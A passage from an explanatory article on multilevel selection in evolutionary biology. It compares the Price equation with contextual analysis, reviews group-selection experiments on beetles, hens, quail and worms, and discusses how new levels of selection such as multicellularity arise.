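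|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | c₂ × 0.09 | c₁ × 0.25 |
| Price equation | (c₁ + c₂) × 0.09 | c₁ × (0.25 − 0.09) |

The group term of the Price equation contains c₁, the effect of an individual's own trait. This is how the by-product gets in.

Contextual analysis runs into trouble in the opposite case. Suppose that each herd's pasture can support only ten foals, and that fast zebras get to the best grass first:

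fitness = 1 + 0.5(A − P)

In the first herd, fast zebras average 1.1 offspring and slow ones 0.6. In the second, where a fast zebra has fewer fast rivals, they average 1.4 and 0.9. Both herds produce exactly ten foals, an example of what biologists call soft selection. The Price equation shows no selection between the herds, but contextual analysis gives a group effect of −0.045, because any zebra has fewer offspring when more of its herd is fast.

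The results for these two cases and for the altruists are:

| Fitness rule | Price: group | Price: individual | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5A | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 + 0.5(A − P) | 0 | 0.080 | −0.045 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| 1 − 0.2A + P | 0.072 | −0.032 | 0.090 | −0.050 | 0.040 |

The two methods agree that selection on groups favours altruism and selection on individuals opposes it, but they disagree about how strong each is. The values from contextual analysis are the same as the benefit and cost in Hamilton's rule, because both approaches measure the group's effect on an individual while holding that individual's own behaviour fixed.

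A variant that Okasha calls the neighbour approach replaces the group's average with the average of the individual's neighbours, because an individual doesn't interact with itself. Neighbours then contribute 0.065 to altruism and the individual's own behaviour contributes −0.025, so the total is still 0.040.

### Why the figures cannot identify the cause

Most researchers who have discussed soft selection think it involves no group selection, as the Price equation implies. Okasha regards it as almost an axiom that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level. Charles Goodnight and colleagues argued in 1992 that soft selection does involve group selection, because an individual's fitness depends on which group it lives in. Okasha concluded, with some reservations, that contextual analysis was preferable on balance because it deals correctly with by-products.

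Thies and Watson argue that neither method is right in general, because each makes a different causal assumption. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait has the same effect on its bearer in any group. The Price equation, read causally, assumes that the trait determines how well its bearer competes with other members for the group's resources. A 2019 draft of the same paper illustrates this with chicks that beg loudly for worms and may attract a cat to the nest. Under the first assumption, each chick gets worms according to its own begging, so a loud nest receives six worms and a quiet one three. Under the second, both nests receive three, and the loudest chick in each takes the largest share. The danger from the cat is a group effect in both cases, but its measured size depends on the assumption.

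The same fitness pattern can occur with or without selection at the higher level. Okasha gives an example with two gene variants, A and B. An organism with two copies of A produces four gametes, one with A and B produces three, and one with two copies of B produces two. Two of the three gametes from the mixed organism carry A. If we treat an organism as a group of two genes, each copy of A leaves two gametes and each copy of B leaves one, whatever its partner. This is the same pattern as in the zebras whose speed helps only themselves, and contextual analysis again finds no group selection. But here the organisms differ in fertility, and A also gets more than its share of a mixed organism's gametes. Thies and Watson conclude that the Price equation correctly detects selection at both levels.

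The rule for soft selection can also have another cause. Suppose that speed saves a zebra from predators in any herd, adding 0.5 offspring, but that fast herds trample their pasture, which costs every member 0.5P. The herds again have equal output, this time because a real group effect of −0.045 cancels a by-product of 0.045. The group-level term of the Price equation is therefore zero, even though the damage to the pasture is real. Okasha and Otsuka argue more generally, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, that the equation's terms have causal meaning only if one first assumes a causal structure.

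Sober and Wilson tried to keep the by-product out of the Price equation's group-selection term by counting individuals as a group only if they affect one another's fitness. The first pair of herds would then not be groups, and the by-product would disappear. But if herd-mates helped each other even slightly, adding 0.01P to everyone's fitness, the herds would become groups and the group-selection term would be 0.046, nearly all of it by-product. Okasha objects to this jump from no group selection to a great deal of it.

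Some of the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. In *Group selection and contextual analysis*, Earnshaw (2015) argues that the Price equation suits MLS2, where groups produce daughter groups, but not MLS1. All the herds above are MLS1 cases, so on his view the Price figures for them do not measure group selection. He also holds that some of the disputed cases have no determinate answer to how much of the total is due to group selection.

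### Four older criteria

Biologists and philosophers have proposed several general tests for selection at a higher level. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba required the group's trait itself to be emergent, a test known as emergent character. This rules out a herd that is fast only because its members are fast, but it rules out too much. In an example of Sober's, lions choose which herd to attack by judging its average speed, so a slow zebra is safer in a fast herd. The average affects survival, so there is a case for group selection even though an average is not emergent.

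Lloyd and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould therefore proposed emergent fitness as the criterion. The group's trait may be an average, as long as its link with the group's fitness is more than the sum of the trait's effects on each bearer. Altruism meets this criterion because groups with many altruists are more productive, whereas they would be less productive if altruism affected only its bearers.

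A third test, associated with Wimsatt and Lloyd, is additivity. By this test, there is no selection on groups if the variation in their fitness is just the sum of separate contributions from their members. *Evaluation of evidence in group selection debates* connects the test with the analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, which made it attractive to people who wanted to check claims about levels against data. But altruism in the groups of ten fails the test, because the altruists' contributions add up in this way.

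Contributions can also fail to add up without interaction. Suppose speed raises an animal's chance of surviving the summer from 0.5 to 0.8, and a thick coat does the same for the winter. The chance of surviving both seasons is the product of the chances for each. The coat therefore adds 0.24 for a fast animal but only 0.15 for a slow one, even though the coat does not affect speed and speed does not affect warmth.

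The philosopher Robert Brandon borrowed the fourth test, screening off, from Wesley Salmon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*. One factor screens off another if, once we know the first, knowing the second doesn't help us further predict the outcome, but not vice versa. In the first pair of herds, a zebra's own speed screens off the make-up of its herd. With soft selection or altruism, predicting an individual's fitness requires both its own type and its group's average, so neither screens off the other.

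Asking about the group's output instead does not help. The share of altruists predicts that output, but so does a full list of the members and their traits, because the list determines the share. A group trait that depends only on the members can never screen off the complete facts about them.

Applied to group selection in the three cases, the criteria give:

| Criterion | Speed helps only its bearer | Soft selection | Altruism |
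|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent character | No | No | No |
| Emergent fitness | No | No | Yes |
| Additivity | No | No | No |
| Screening off | No | No verdict | No verdict |

Only emergent fitness separates altruism from the other two. But to apply it, researchers need a method for finding out whether the link is emergent, and if they use contextual analysis for this, they face the difficulty with soft selection again.

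### Changing the group to find the cause

Thies and Watson propose an experiment to decide between the two causal explanations. Their example comes from work by Omar Eldakar and colleagues on water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more often than other males on the same patch of water, but females leave patches where males harass them a lot, so every male there has fewer potential mates. Eldakar and colleagues used contextual analysis because it controls for by-products. Thies and Watson reply that it does so only if a male's aggression brings him the same advantage on every patch. They think it is perhaps more plausible that males compete for the females who stay, which is the assumption behind the Price equation.

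To find out, one could stop females from leaving, which removes the group effect but not the competition between males. If a male's success then depends only on his own aggressiveness, contextual analysis was appropriate. If his success still depends on the other males, the Price equation fits better. Thies and Watson don't claim that this experiment is possible in every species, and they accept that both causal accounts may be wrong in some cases.

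Neither comparison is possible when all members of a group are alike. In Sober's uniform herds, every fast zebra lives in a fast herd, so nobody can compare fast zebras in different company, and the coefficients of contextual analysis are undefined. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, deal with this problem by asking what fitness an individual would have, with the same traits, if it lived outside any group. They call this its counterfactual fitness. The total then has two parts:

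total = Cov(counterfactual fitness, trait) + Cov(actual − counterfactual fitness, trait)

Suppose a zebra living alone would have 1.5 offspring if fast and 1.0 if slow. In the uniform herds, fast zebras have 1.8, because lions avoid their herds, and slow ones still have 1.0. With equal numbers of each, total selection is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.200. Of this, 0.125 would occur without herds, and the remaining 0.075 depends on them. The Price equation would assign all 0.200 to the group level.

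Shelton and Michod developed the method for a model of volvocine algae, a family of green algae that includes both single cells and colonies. In the model, cells that invest more in growth multiply faster but die more often, and living in a larger colony lowers the risk of death. All the cells in a colony are identical, so the Price equation counts all the selection as group selection, however little living in a colony affects them. With counterfactual fitness, the group-specific part of selection shrinks gradually to zero as the benefit of living in a colony does.

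They therefore count selection that would occur without groups as a form of individual selection, distinct from competition inside a group. On their account, a population with two levels can undergo at least three kinds of selection at once.

The counterfactual is less clear for social traits. An altruist living alone might have 0.8 offspring if its help is useless without a group, or 0.9 if it still receives its own share. The first value gives −0.050 for individual selection, the same as contextual analysis, and the second gives −0.025, the same as the neighbour approach. To choose between these values, researchers have to know what the altruist does.

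### Whether selection on a whole can add anything

All these methods assume that selection on groups could be something over and above what happens to their members. An argument from the philosophy of mind puts this in doubt. Jaegwon Kim argued that if events in the brain fully explain why someone raises a hand, there is nothing left for a separate mental cause to explain. Applied to groups, the argument runs as follows:

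1. A group's traits depend entirely on its members and how they are arranged.
2. The members and their interactions are therefore enough to explain the group's output.
3. If one cause is enough, a second adds nothing.
4. So selection on groups adds nothing to what happens among their members.

Okasha considers and rejects this as an argument against genuine selection on collectives. He accepts that selection on collectives depends on something that particles do, but denies that this has to be selection among particles. In the altruists' case, the members' work explains the windbreak, which in turn explains why the group does well, and neither step requires some members to have more offspring than others. The argument would also count against selection on organisms, since organisms depend on their cells just as completely, and few people who doubt group selection would accept that conclusion.

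Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, thinks Okasha's reply fails because groups of limited size cannot succeed in the long run independently of their members. Altruists could not take over a population while the groups they make up died out. He gives the same reason against separating MLS1 from MLS2. Bourrat allows an exception for species, whose size may have no limit. He concludes that selection at one level cannot be independent of selection at another in the strong, ontological sense.

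This is compatible with the windbreak explaining why altruists spread, but talk of levels "in conflict" needs a weaker reading. Bourrat calls selection at two levels weakly independent if its strength at one level can change without a change at the other, even though the group's fitness still depends on its members'. He tests this on two groups of two individuals, with trait values of 1 and 2 in the first group and 2 and 3 in the second. Each individual has as many offspring as its trait value. The Price equation gives a strength of selection of 0.5 between groups and within each. Bourrat then changes the trait of one individual in the second group from 2 to 1 without changing its number of offspring. Selection within that group falls to 0.25, as it should, but selection between groups rises to 1. Contextual analysis also fails a similar test, and Bourrat proposes a different division of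 the Price equation instead.

Ellen Clarke described cases in which changes to several individuals cancel out and leave selection between groups as it was. Bourrat replies that such cases are too special to establish independence, and that a fair test should make the smallest possible change. His test is also doubtful because giving one animal a different trait but the same number of offspring breaks the rule that connects trait and fitness for that animal alone, which shifts the whole regression when there are so few points. One can instead change the rule for every animal. If the cost of altruism rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the individual term in contextual analysis goes from −0.050 to −0.075 and the group term stays at 0.090. So if altruism works as contextual analysis assumes, the individual and group causes can vary separately, although the group's fitness still depends entirely on its members.

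### Levels of selection and levels of organisation

Eronen and Ramsey argue in *What are the 'Levels' in Levels of Selection?* that levels of selection are distinct from levels of organisation. Much of this debate instead starts from a list of levels of organisation and asks at which of them selection acts. Tissues and organs appear on most such lists, but they don't generally reproduce and compete as cells and organisms do.

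Okasha proposed two requirements for deciding which levels count. The entities at a level must affect one another's fitness, and they must be homologous with (share an evolutionary origin with) organisms that live or once lived freely. The second requirement excludes organs, but Eronen and Ramsey object that it excludes too much. It would rule out a troop of monkeys, which is not homologous with any free-living organism. It would also make the status of genes and chromosomes depend on unsettled questions about the origin of life, which have no bearing on whether one chromosome is outcompeting another in a mouse today.

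Their own proposal requires only that particles are nested in collectives and that each separately undergoes natural selection. It needs no general definition of levels of organisation, and a finding about one kind of collective does not automatically extend to everything else at the same level. But the requirement that selection be separate still has to exclude by-products. Whether a fleet herd of deer undergoes selection of its own depends on whether a deer's chances would change if it lived in a different herd.

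## Experiments on selection between groups and within organisms

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by doing the selecting themselves. If they choose which groups or individuals found the next generation, they know at which level they applied selection. They can then look for what changed and ask whether selection at another level would have had the same effect.

### Beetles, cress and wasps

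Michael Wade did the first experiments on selection between groups, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he selected among whole populations every 37 days, for larger adult numbers in one treatment and smaller numbers in another. A control series showed how selection among individual beetles affected population size. The populations responded to group selection within three or four generations.

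Population size is a property of a group, so it must have evolved through some change in the individual beetles. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* attributes the evolution of population size in *Tribolium* to cannibalism, a heritable behaviour in which larvae eat eggs. Populations whose larvae eat fewer eggs grow larger. One would probably not have predicted this outcome from selection among individuals, since a larva that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a future competitor.

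Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, describes his 1985 experiment, which selected for leaf area at two levels in the cress *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants. To select groups, he kept the three populations with the largest or smallest average leaf area. To select individuals, he bred from the eight plants with the largest or smallest leaves in each surviving population. Random choice was a third option at each level, which gave nine combinations. This design let him detect the effect of group selection even when selection on individuals favoured the same trait.

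Group selection changed leaf area in the expected direction, but selection on individuals can shift a trait in the opposite direction. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles for a high emigration rate produced lines that emigrated less. In both cases, the trait depended partly on how individuals affected one another.

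Goodnight lists 12 sets of laboratory studies of group selection, all of which found a significant response, usually larger than biologists had expected from classical models. However, eight of the 12 used flour beetles, and later results have been less uniform. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, housed female *Nasonia* wasps in groups of five and gave them fly pupae to lay eggs in. He selected the groups that produced the most adult offspring per pupa, but the average number did not rise. The sex ratio did change, perhaps because females produce a larger share of sons after meeting other females, which would not require any genetic change. Dimond points out that five wasps in a vial count as a group on some definitions, in which case the group failed to respond to selection, but not on others, in which case the experiment did not test group selection.

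### Caged hens

Laying hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports on a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. He housed the offspring of each father together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. The results were:

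| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived per year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Better survival also accounts for more than half of the extra eggs, because at the original laying rate, hens that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. By the sixth generation, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens caged alone, whose mortality was 9.1 per cent.

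The unselected hens lived alone, so a comparison with them cannot establish how much mortality in shared cages would have fallen without selection, for instance through better care. The USDA Agricultural Research Service gives a more direct comparison. In communal cages, 20 per cent of hens from a line selected for gentler behaviour died, against 54 per cent of a control line and 89 per cent of a commercial line.

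Breeding from the best individual layers had the opposite effect. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, recall an experiment in which selection on individual hens from the same original population reduced survival. Those hens pecked each other's feathers extensively, and their annual egg production fell. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, more than 20 years of selection in one commercial line raised egg production but also increased deaths from aggression and cannibalism about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

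### Indirect genetic effects

An indirect genetic effect is a heritable effect of one individual on another's trait. A hen's genes have a direct effect on how many eggs she lays, but if they make her a bully, they also affect how many eggs her cage mates lay. A breeder who records only her own eggs may select her because bullying raised her count, and the next generation will then contain more bullies.

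Muir and colleagues measured these effects in Japanese quail, which also fight and eat one another. They bred for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage and a fixed daily ration of feed. In one programme, the birds in each cage shared a father, and in the other, they all had different fathers. The team selected individual birds in both programmes, using a standard statistical method that estimates a bird's breeding value from its own and its relatives' weights. In the family cages, those relatives were also its cage mates, so the estimate partly reflected the whole cage's performance. Birds that died before weighing counted as zero.

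A new group of chicks hatched every three weeks. From one hatch to the next, average weight rose by 1.30 grams in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. In the later hatches, 6.6 per cent of birds in family cages and 8.5 per cent in mixed cages died from fighting and cannibalism.

The team's estimates of the genetic effects explain most of the difference. A bird's weight is the sum of its own direct effect, the indirect effects of its 15 cage mates and influences that are not genetic. Its total heritable contribution to the cage is therefore:

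total contribution = direct effect + 15 × indirect effect

The variance of the direct effect was 24.6 and that of the indirect effect 1.04, so their standard deviations were about 5 grams and 1 gram. Each bird's indirect effect acts on 15 cage mates, so a bird one standard deviation above average in its indirect effect adds about 15 grams to the cage, three times as much as a bird equally far above average in its direct effect. The covariance between the two effects was −1.2, so birds with genes for high weight tended to make their cage mates lighter.

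Selection on a bird's own weight raises the average only as far as own weight and total contribution vary together. If the cage mates are unrelated, this covariance is:

24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6

Without indirect effects, the response to selection would be 24.6, so competition cancels almost three quarters of the expected gain. If the covariance between direct and indirect effects were −2 instead of −1.2, the response would be −5.4, and breeding from the heaviest birds would make the next generation lighter. Reversals like those in the hens and the cress can arise this way.

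In the family cages, a bird's cage mates are half-siblings with a relatedness of 1/4, so they tend to share its indirect effect. If it is heavy, this is partly because birds with similar genes treated it well. That adds a further term:

1/4 × 15 × (−1.2 + 15 × 1.04) = 54

In the family cages, the covariance rises to 60.6, about nine times its value in the mixed cages. With the additional credit for the cage's performance, the predicted gains were 1.8 grams per hatch in the family cages and 0.1 in the mixed ones. The observed gains did not differ significantly from these predictions.

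A theory that assigns every effect to the genes of some individual thus predicted the response. Selection of individuals failed in the mixed cages because a bird's own weight is a poor measure of how its genes affect the cage as a whole. Muir and colleagues calculate that a breeder who keeps relatives together and gives group performance a weighting of only 20 per cent would achieve nearly as much as one who selects whole groups. This would also avoid the increase in inbreeding that occurs because whole-group selection leaves few families to breed from.

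### The kin selection reading

Hamilton's rule also explains the result with the hens. All the hens in a cage had the same father, so a hen with a gene for violent pecking tended to kill others that carried it. Muir kept or rejected each cage as a whole, so a hen that laid more eggs by bullying her cage mates was no more likely than they were to become a parent. Restraint therefore didn't reduce a hen's chance of becoming a parent relative to her cage mates, and under Hamilton's rule a trait that helps relatives without reducing its bearer's own reproduction will spread.

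The beetle results can be read in a similar way. Each of Wade's new populations was founded from a single old one, so relatives stayed together, and a larva that spared an egg was likely to spare a relative. The quail experiment supports this reading most directly, because families and mixed groups responded so differently under the same general method. It does not completely isolate the effect of relatedness, since the family cages also changed how much credit a bird received for its cage mates' weights.

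Goodnight accepts that kin selection is a form of multilevel selection, but he objects to reading the r in Hamilton's rule only as shared ancestry. He takes r to measure how much of the variation in a trait lies between groups. Relatives living together can cause such variation, but so can shared diseases, learned behaviour and members who punish anyone who deviates.

Goodnight also points out that a trait's heritability, and therefore its response to selection, can differ between levels. Suppose selection between groups favours altruism with a strength of 0.03 and selection on individuals opposes it with a strength of 0.05. If heritability is 0.4 for differences between groups and 0.2 for differences between individuals, the responses are 0.012 and −0.010, and altruism increases slightly despite the stronger selection against it. This calculation leaves out the effect that a change at one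 level has on the other. Heritability can be higher for groups than for individuals if a trait depends on combinations of genes, or of individuals, that stay together when one group founds another. He concedes that biologists do not understand well how to measure group heritability, or even how to define it.

### Selection on whole communities

Groups can contain more than one species. In experiments published in 1990, Goodnight kept *Tribolium castaneum* together with a related beetle, *Tribolium confusum*, and selected whole communities for a high or low value of one of four traits: the population size or the emigration rate of either species. All four traits responded to selection.

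He then separated the species to find out what had changed. When he kept each species alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When he paired a selected species with unselected beetles of the other species, the differences in emigration rate returned but those in population size did not. Emigration therefore depended on the presence of the other species, whatever its genes, while population size depended on the partners having gone through selection together.

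Goodnight concludes that selection on communities can act on genetic variation that selection on individuals cannot. His results support this for combinations of species, because no beetle inherits genes from both species. But selection on individuals can change how beetles of one species treat the other, and the two species can adapt to each other without selection among communities.

The population-size result also suggests one way a response to community selection could be lost. The differences survived only while the selected partners stayed together, so the response may disappear if a community breaks up or founds new communities from a sample that lacks some partners. This risk should be greater in communities with many species. Even so, in a 2000 experiment that Goodnight includes in his list, Swenson and colleagues obtained responses from microbial communities containing many species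 they had not identified. They selected some communities for their effect on the growth of a test plant and others for their effect on acidity (pH).

### Mitochondria inside worms

Experimenters often don't need to impose selection below the level of the organism, because the parts of a body already compete. Gitschlag and colleagues measured selection at each level separately in *C. elegans* and found that competition within worms favours a mitochondrial deletion, while selection between worms opposes it.

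A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two processes could hold the deletion at about 60 per cent in populations made up only of carriers. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of worm:

| Share of genomes with the deletion | Offspring per worm |
|---|---|
| 40% | 12 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 80% | 8 |

The parents' average share is 60 per cent. If every offspring had the same share as its parent, the next generation's average would be 57.3 per cent, because the worms with the fewest deletions leave the most offspring. Selection between worms therefore lowers the average by 2.7 percentage points. If competition inside the body raises it by 2.7 points between one adult generation and the next, the average stays at 60 per cent. In the Price equation with worms as the units, the fall is the covariance term and the rise is the transmission term.

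Considering only one of these processes would lead us to predict, wrongly, that the deletion takes over or that it disappears. Dubie and colleagues found that a deletion was very common in a line with little selection between worms. This fits the account, although it was a different deletion and may also have spread at a different rate. The balance also depends on the environment. Gitschlag and colleagues found that the worms' nutrition affected how the deletion fared at both levels, so a measurement under one diet may not hold under another.

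### Selection in wild populations

Breeding experiments show how groups can change when a breeder discards most of them in every generation, but not how often similar selection happens in nature, where groups may rarely die out, may exchange members freely, or may hardly differ. To find that out, biologists have to measure selection that they did not impose.

Goodnight describes a field study of jewelweed, *Impatiens capensis*, by Stevens and colleagues (1995). The plants grew in a continuous stand without separate groups. The team found that plants more than 25 centimetres away had little influence on an individual's fitness, so they treated the plants within that distance as its group. They used contextual analysis to separate the effect of a plant's own size from that of its neighbours' size.

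Larger plants survived better and produced more open flowers, and their neighbours' size had no significant effect on either. Jewelweed also has closed flowers that fertilise themselves, and for these there was selection at both levels. A plant produced more closed flowers if it was large and fewer if its neighbours were large, and the two effects were about equally strong. This is the pattern of soft selection, in which a patch of ground yields about the same number of closed flowers whichever plants grow on it, and the plants compete for shares of that number.

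Contextual analysis counts this as group selection and the Price equation does not, so whether the study found group selection in the wild depends on which method suits the case. Godfrey-Smith's objection to multilevel descriptions of populations without real groups also applies. Stevens and colleagues preferred the term "multilevel selection" to "group selection". The analysis also covers only one generation, so it cannot show that the population evolved. According to Goodnight, as of 2005 no experiment had tested whether multilevel selection in nature leads to the responses seen in the laboratory.

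A newer method looks for the effects of selection over many generations in family trees built from genetic sequences. Bonetti Franceschi and Volz proposed it in 2024 and applied it to about 1.2 million sequences of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. A mutation that helps the virus multiply inside a patient but makes it less likely to infect other people should leave two signs:

- It appears in the tree more often than chance would predict, because it succeeds within patients.
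- The branches that carry it are smaller and die out sooner than others, because it spreads poorly between patients.

They allowed for changes in the epidemic over time by comparing each branch that carried the mutation with its closest relative that did not descend from it.

Nobody knows for certain which mutations in the real virus have opposite effects at the two levels, so the real data cannot show how reliable the method is. Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, therefore tested it on simulated epidemics in which they had set those effects. Most simulations had 200,000 people and ran for 650 days. To make the method work on these data, the team compared each branch with many others instead of with one close relative. The method then detected mutations that changed fitness by 30 per cent,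 but not those that changed it by 10 per cent. It still worked when they added vaccination, public health measures and new strains of the virus.

Differences in mutation rate can also produce the two signs. Some sites in a genome mutate more often than others, so a harmful mutation at one of these sites would appear many times and leave small branches even if it gave the virus no advantage inside a patient. Moreno and colleagues calculated the expected number of appearances from the average across other sites, so their frequency test would not rule this out. To confirm that selection acts in opposite directions at the two levels, researchers would also have to measure how fast virus with the mutation multiplies within a host, as Gitschlag and colleagues did for the deletion in worms.

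## How new levels of selection arise

Every experiment described so far began with existing levels of organisation. Wade had beetles to put into populations, and the worms had bodies in which mitochondria could compete. But for most of the history of life, all organisms were single cells. Lewontin set out conditions for which entities selection can act on, but he took the nesting of cells in organisms and organisms in groups as given. Okasha points out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that biologists now treat this nesting as something to explain.

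This change weakens a common argument against group selection. Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, quotes the geneticist Jerry Coyne, who said he could think of nothing in evolution that needs group selection to explain it. Michod replies that Coyne's "individuals" are groups of cells. Selection on multicellular organisms can't explain how the first ones arose, because there were none yet for it to act on. Clarke adds that even if selection acted at only one level today, it could not always have acted at that level.

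In 1995 Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry defined a major transition as a change after which entities that once replicated on their own can replicate only as parts of a larger whole. They also counted changes in how information is stored and passed on, such as the origin of human language. Okasha prefers to keep only the first definition, because the events it covers resemble one another: genes joined into cells, simple cells into complex ones, cells into multicellular organisms, and insects into colonies.

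The biologist David Queller called a transition "fraternal" if the units that join are close relatives, like the cells of an embryo, and "egalitarian" if they are unrelated. The mitochondria in the worms descend from bacteria that took part in an egalitarian transition. Okasha thinks the record does not settle whether life tends towards new levels. Multicellular life has evolved at least sixteen times, but most lineages of bacteria and other simple cells have never made a transition.

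### From clusters of cells to organisms

Biologists often divide the transition from single cells to multicellular organisms into steps. Cells form groups, cooperate, limit cheating, divide labour and lose the ability to reproduce alone.

The step from single cells to groups can be small, as in the volvocine algae. In a single-celled species, a cell grows to several times its original size and then divides several times in quick succession. If the daughter cells stick together for a while, they form a colony descended from one cell. Shelton and Michod suggest that the earliest colonies inherited this single-cell start from their solitary ancestors. It would have kept conflict low from the beginning, because cells with one recent ancestor differ little, so selection within the colony has little to act on.

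Cooperation can also begin with something solitary cells already did. These algae swim with flagella, which interfere with cell division, so a lone cell has to trade swimming against reproducing. In a colony, keeping flagella for longer becomes altruistic, because the cell moves its neighbours too while delaying its own reproduction.

Cheats can exploit a colony of altruists. In Michod and Roze's 1997 model, each group grows from one cell for 40 units of time, and groups with more cooperators produce more offspring. In 0.3 per cent of divisions, a cooperator produces a defector, which contributes nothing to the group and divides 1.1 times as fast as a cooperator.

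Suppose that cooperators double in each of 40 rounds, while defectors multiply by 2.14 (2 to the power of 1.1). In a group that starts from one cooperator, mutation alone would turn about 11 per cent of the cells into defectors, but their faster division raises that share to about 41 per cent.

Michod and Roze then introduced a variant of a second gene, which sets aside a germ line, a separate line of cells from which all the group's offspring come. These cells divide for only 5 units of time, and after 5 rounds the same calculation gives 1.7 per cent defectors. The variant spreads in the model despite having a drawback, because groups that carry it pass on more cooperators. Its copies therefore tend to be in the same cells as the gene for cooperation and spread with it. In the published run, the frequency of cooperation rises from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. The heritability of group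 fitness, measured by how closely offspring groups match their parents, rises from about 0.6 to almost 1.

The model supports Clarke's answer in the dispute over policing. It starts without a germ line, and selection can spread one if groups differ in their share of cooperators. Michod found similar results for policing, programmed cell death and a fixed group size.

A germ line is also a division of labour, but real lineages need not evolve it in the order the model describes. In the alga *Pleodorina starrii*, small somatic (body) cells only swim, while the larger cells both swim and reproduce. This lineage evolved specialised body cells before specialised germ cells. Michod suggests that the genes behind specialised body cells may once have helped solitary cells respond to stress.

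Once cells have specialised as germ or soma, neither kind does well alone, because germ cells survive poorly and somatic cells cannot reproduce. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, discuss a model by Libby and colleagues in which this dependence works as a ratchet. Mutations that help a cell inside a group but harm it outside accumulate until cells cannot easily return to solitary life, even in an environment that favours it.

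Okasha warns against assuming that groups tend to complete all these steps. Moderate cooperation may be stable and lead to no further steps. A transition also need not involve cheats. Paul Rainey and colleagues complained in 2014 that microbiologists were calling any substance a microbe releases a "public good", without checking whether making it reduced the microbe's fitness or whether it was useful to others.

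### How groups first come to reproduce

Rainey and Kerr objected that Michod's model assumes groups can already produce offspring groups. Rainey had earlier called this a catch-22, because selection cannot act on groups until they reproduce at different rates, but newly formed groups have no means of reproducing.

Michod answers that his model begins only with cells that gather into groups, some more productive than others, and that the germ line turns this into true group reproduction. The germ line does explain why offspring groups come to resemble their parents more closely. But the model assumes from the first generation that each group grows from a single cell and releases single cells that found new groups, and the origin of that cycle still has to be explained.

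In 2020 Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey proposed that the environment could supply it, a process they call ecological scaffolding. In their model, cells live in patches with limited food, and every so often some of them disperse to fresh patches. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that one cell settles in each patch, that the patch has food for 1,023 divisions, and that half the cells die each day once the food is gone. Fast cells double every day and slow cells every two days:

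| Founder of the patch | Cells on day 10 | Cells on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cell | 1,024 | 1 |
| Slow cell | 32 | 1,024 |

If dispersal happens on day 20, patches of slow cells send out about a thousand times as many founders as patches of fast cells, although fast cells would win in any patch that contained both. If it happens on day 10, fast growth wins everywhere. The patches meet Lewontin's conditions without having any adaptations of their own. They vary because their founders differ, they produce new patches at different rates, and new patches resemble the ones their founders came from.

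Group adaptations can then evolve. Black and colleagues also let cells produce a second type that cannot disperse but helps the others disperse, much as somatic cells serve a germ line. Bourrat and colleagues explain that this raises dispersal without slowing the cells' growth as much.

Michod sees nothing new in the model, because the patches can undergo selection only because the cells inside them already vary, reproduce and inherit, as in every model of multilevel selection. He is right that scaffolding does not create selection out of things that lack it. But it does suggest where a group life cycle could come from before any gene produced one, which his own model leaves unexplained. We cannot tell from a model whether patchy environments actually started any transition in nature.

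### Whether fitness passes from cells to groups

Michod describes a transition as a transfer of fitness. As altruism spreads, cell-level fitness falls and group-level fitness rises. By the end, the two have "decoupled", meaning that the group does well but its cells would do badly if they left it.

Bourrat and colleagues reply that the fitness of cells and the fitness of groups cannot come apart if both are measured over the same events. They distinguish three ways of measuring how fast cells multiply:

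- within a single group, ignoring the births and deaths of groups
- alone, as if the cells could not form groups (the counterfactual fitness described earlier)
- across the whole population, as groups grow, reproduce and die

Only the last covers the same events as the fitness of groups, and it always gives the same value. If ten groups averaging 100 cells become twenty groups averaging 100 cells, the cells have doubled as well. To prove this generally, Bourrat and colleagues sort groups by size. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the number of groups in each size class and k₁, k₂ and so on the number of cells in a group of that class. The total number of cells is then:

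n = k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + ...

Once the mix of sizes is stable, every c multiplies by the same factor, λ, at each step. So n multiplies by λ too, and the long-term growth rate is ln λ for both cells and groups. The proof fails only if groups can grow or shrink without limit, which Bourrat and colleagues consider unrealistic for these transitions.

Michod concedes that "transfer" wrongly suggests a fixed quantity that moves between levels. He now says that group fitness decouples from the fitness that cells would have alone. Bourrat and colleagues accept comparing the two as a way to detect trade-offs, but deny that anything can be transferred from a fitness that no cell has. *From fitness-centered to trait-centered explanations* makes the related criticism that the conditions this approach sets for a transition are too weak to identify one.

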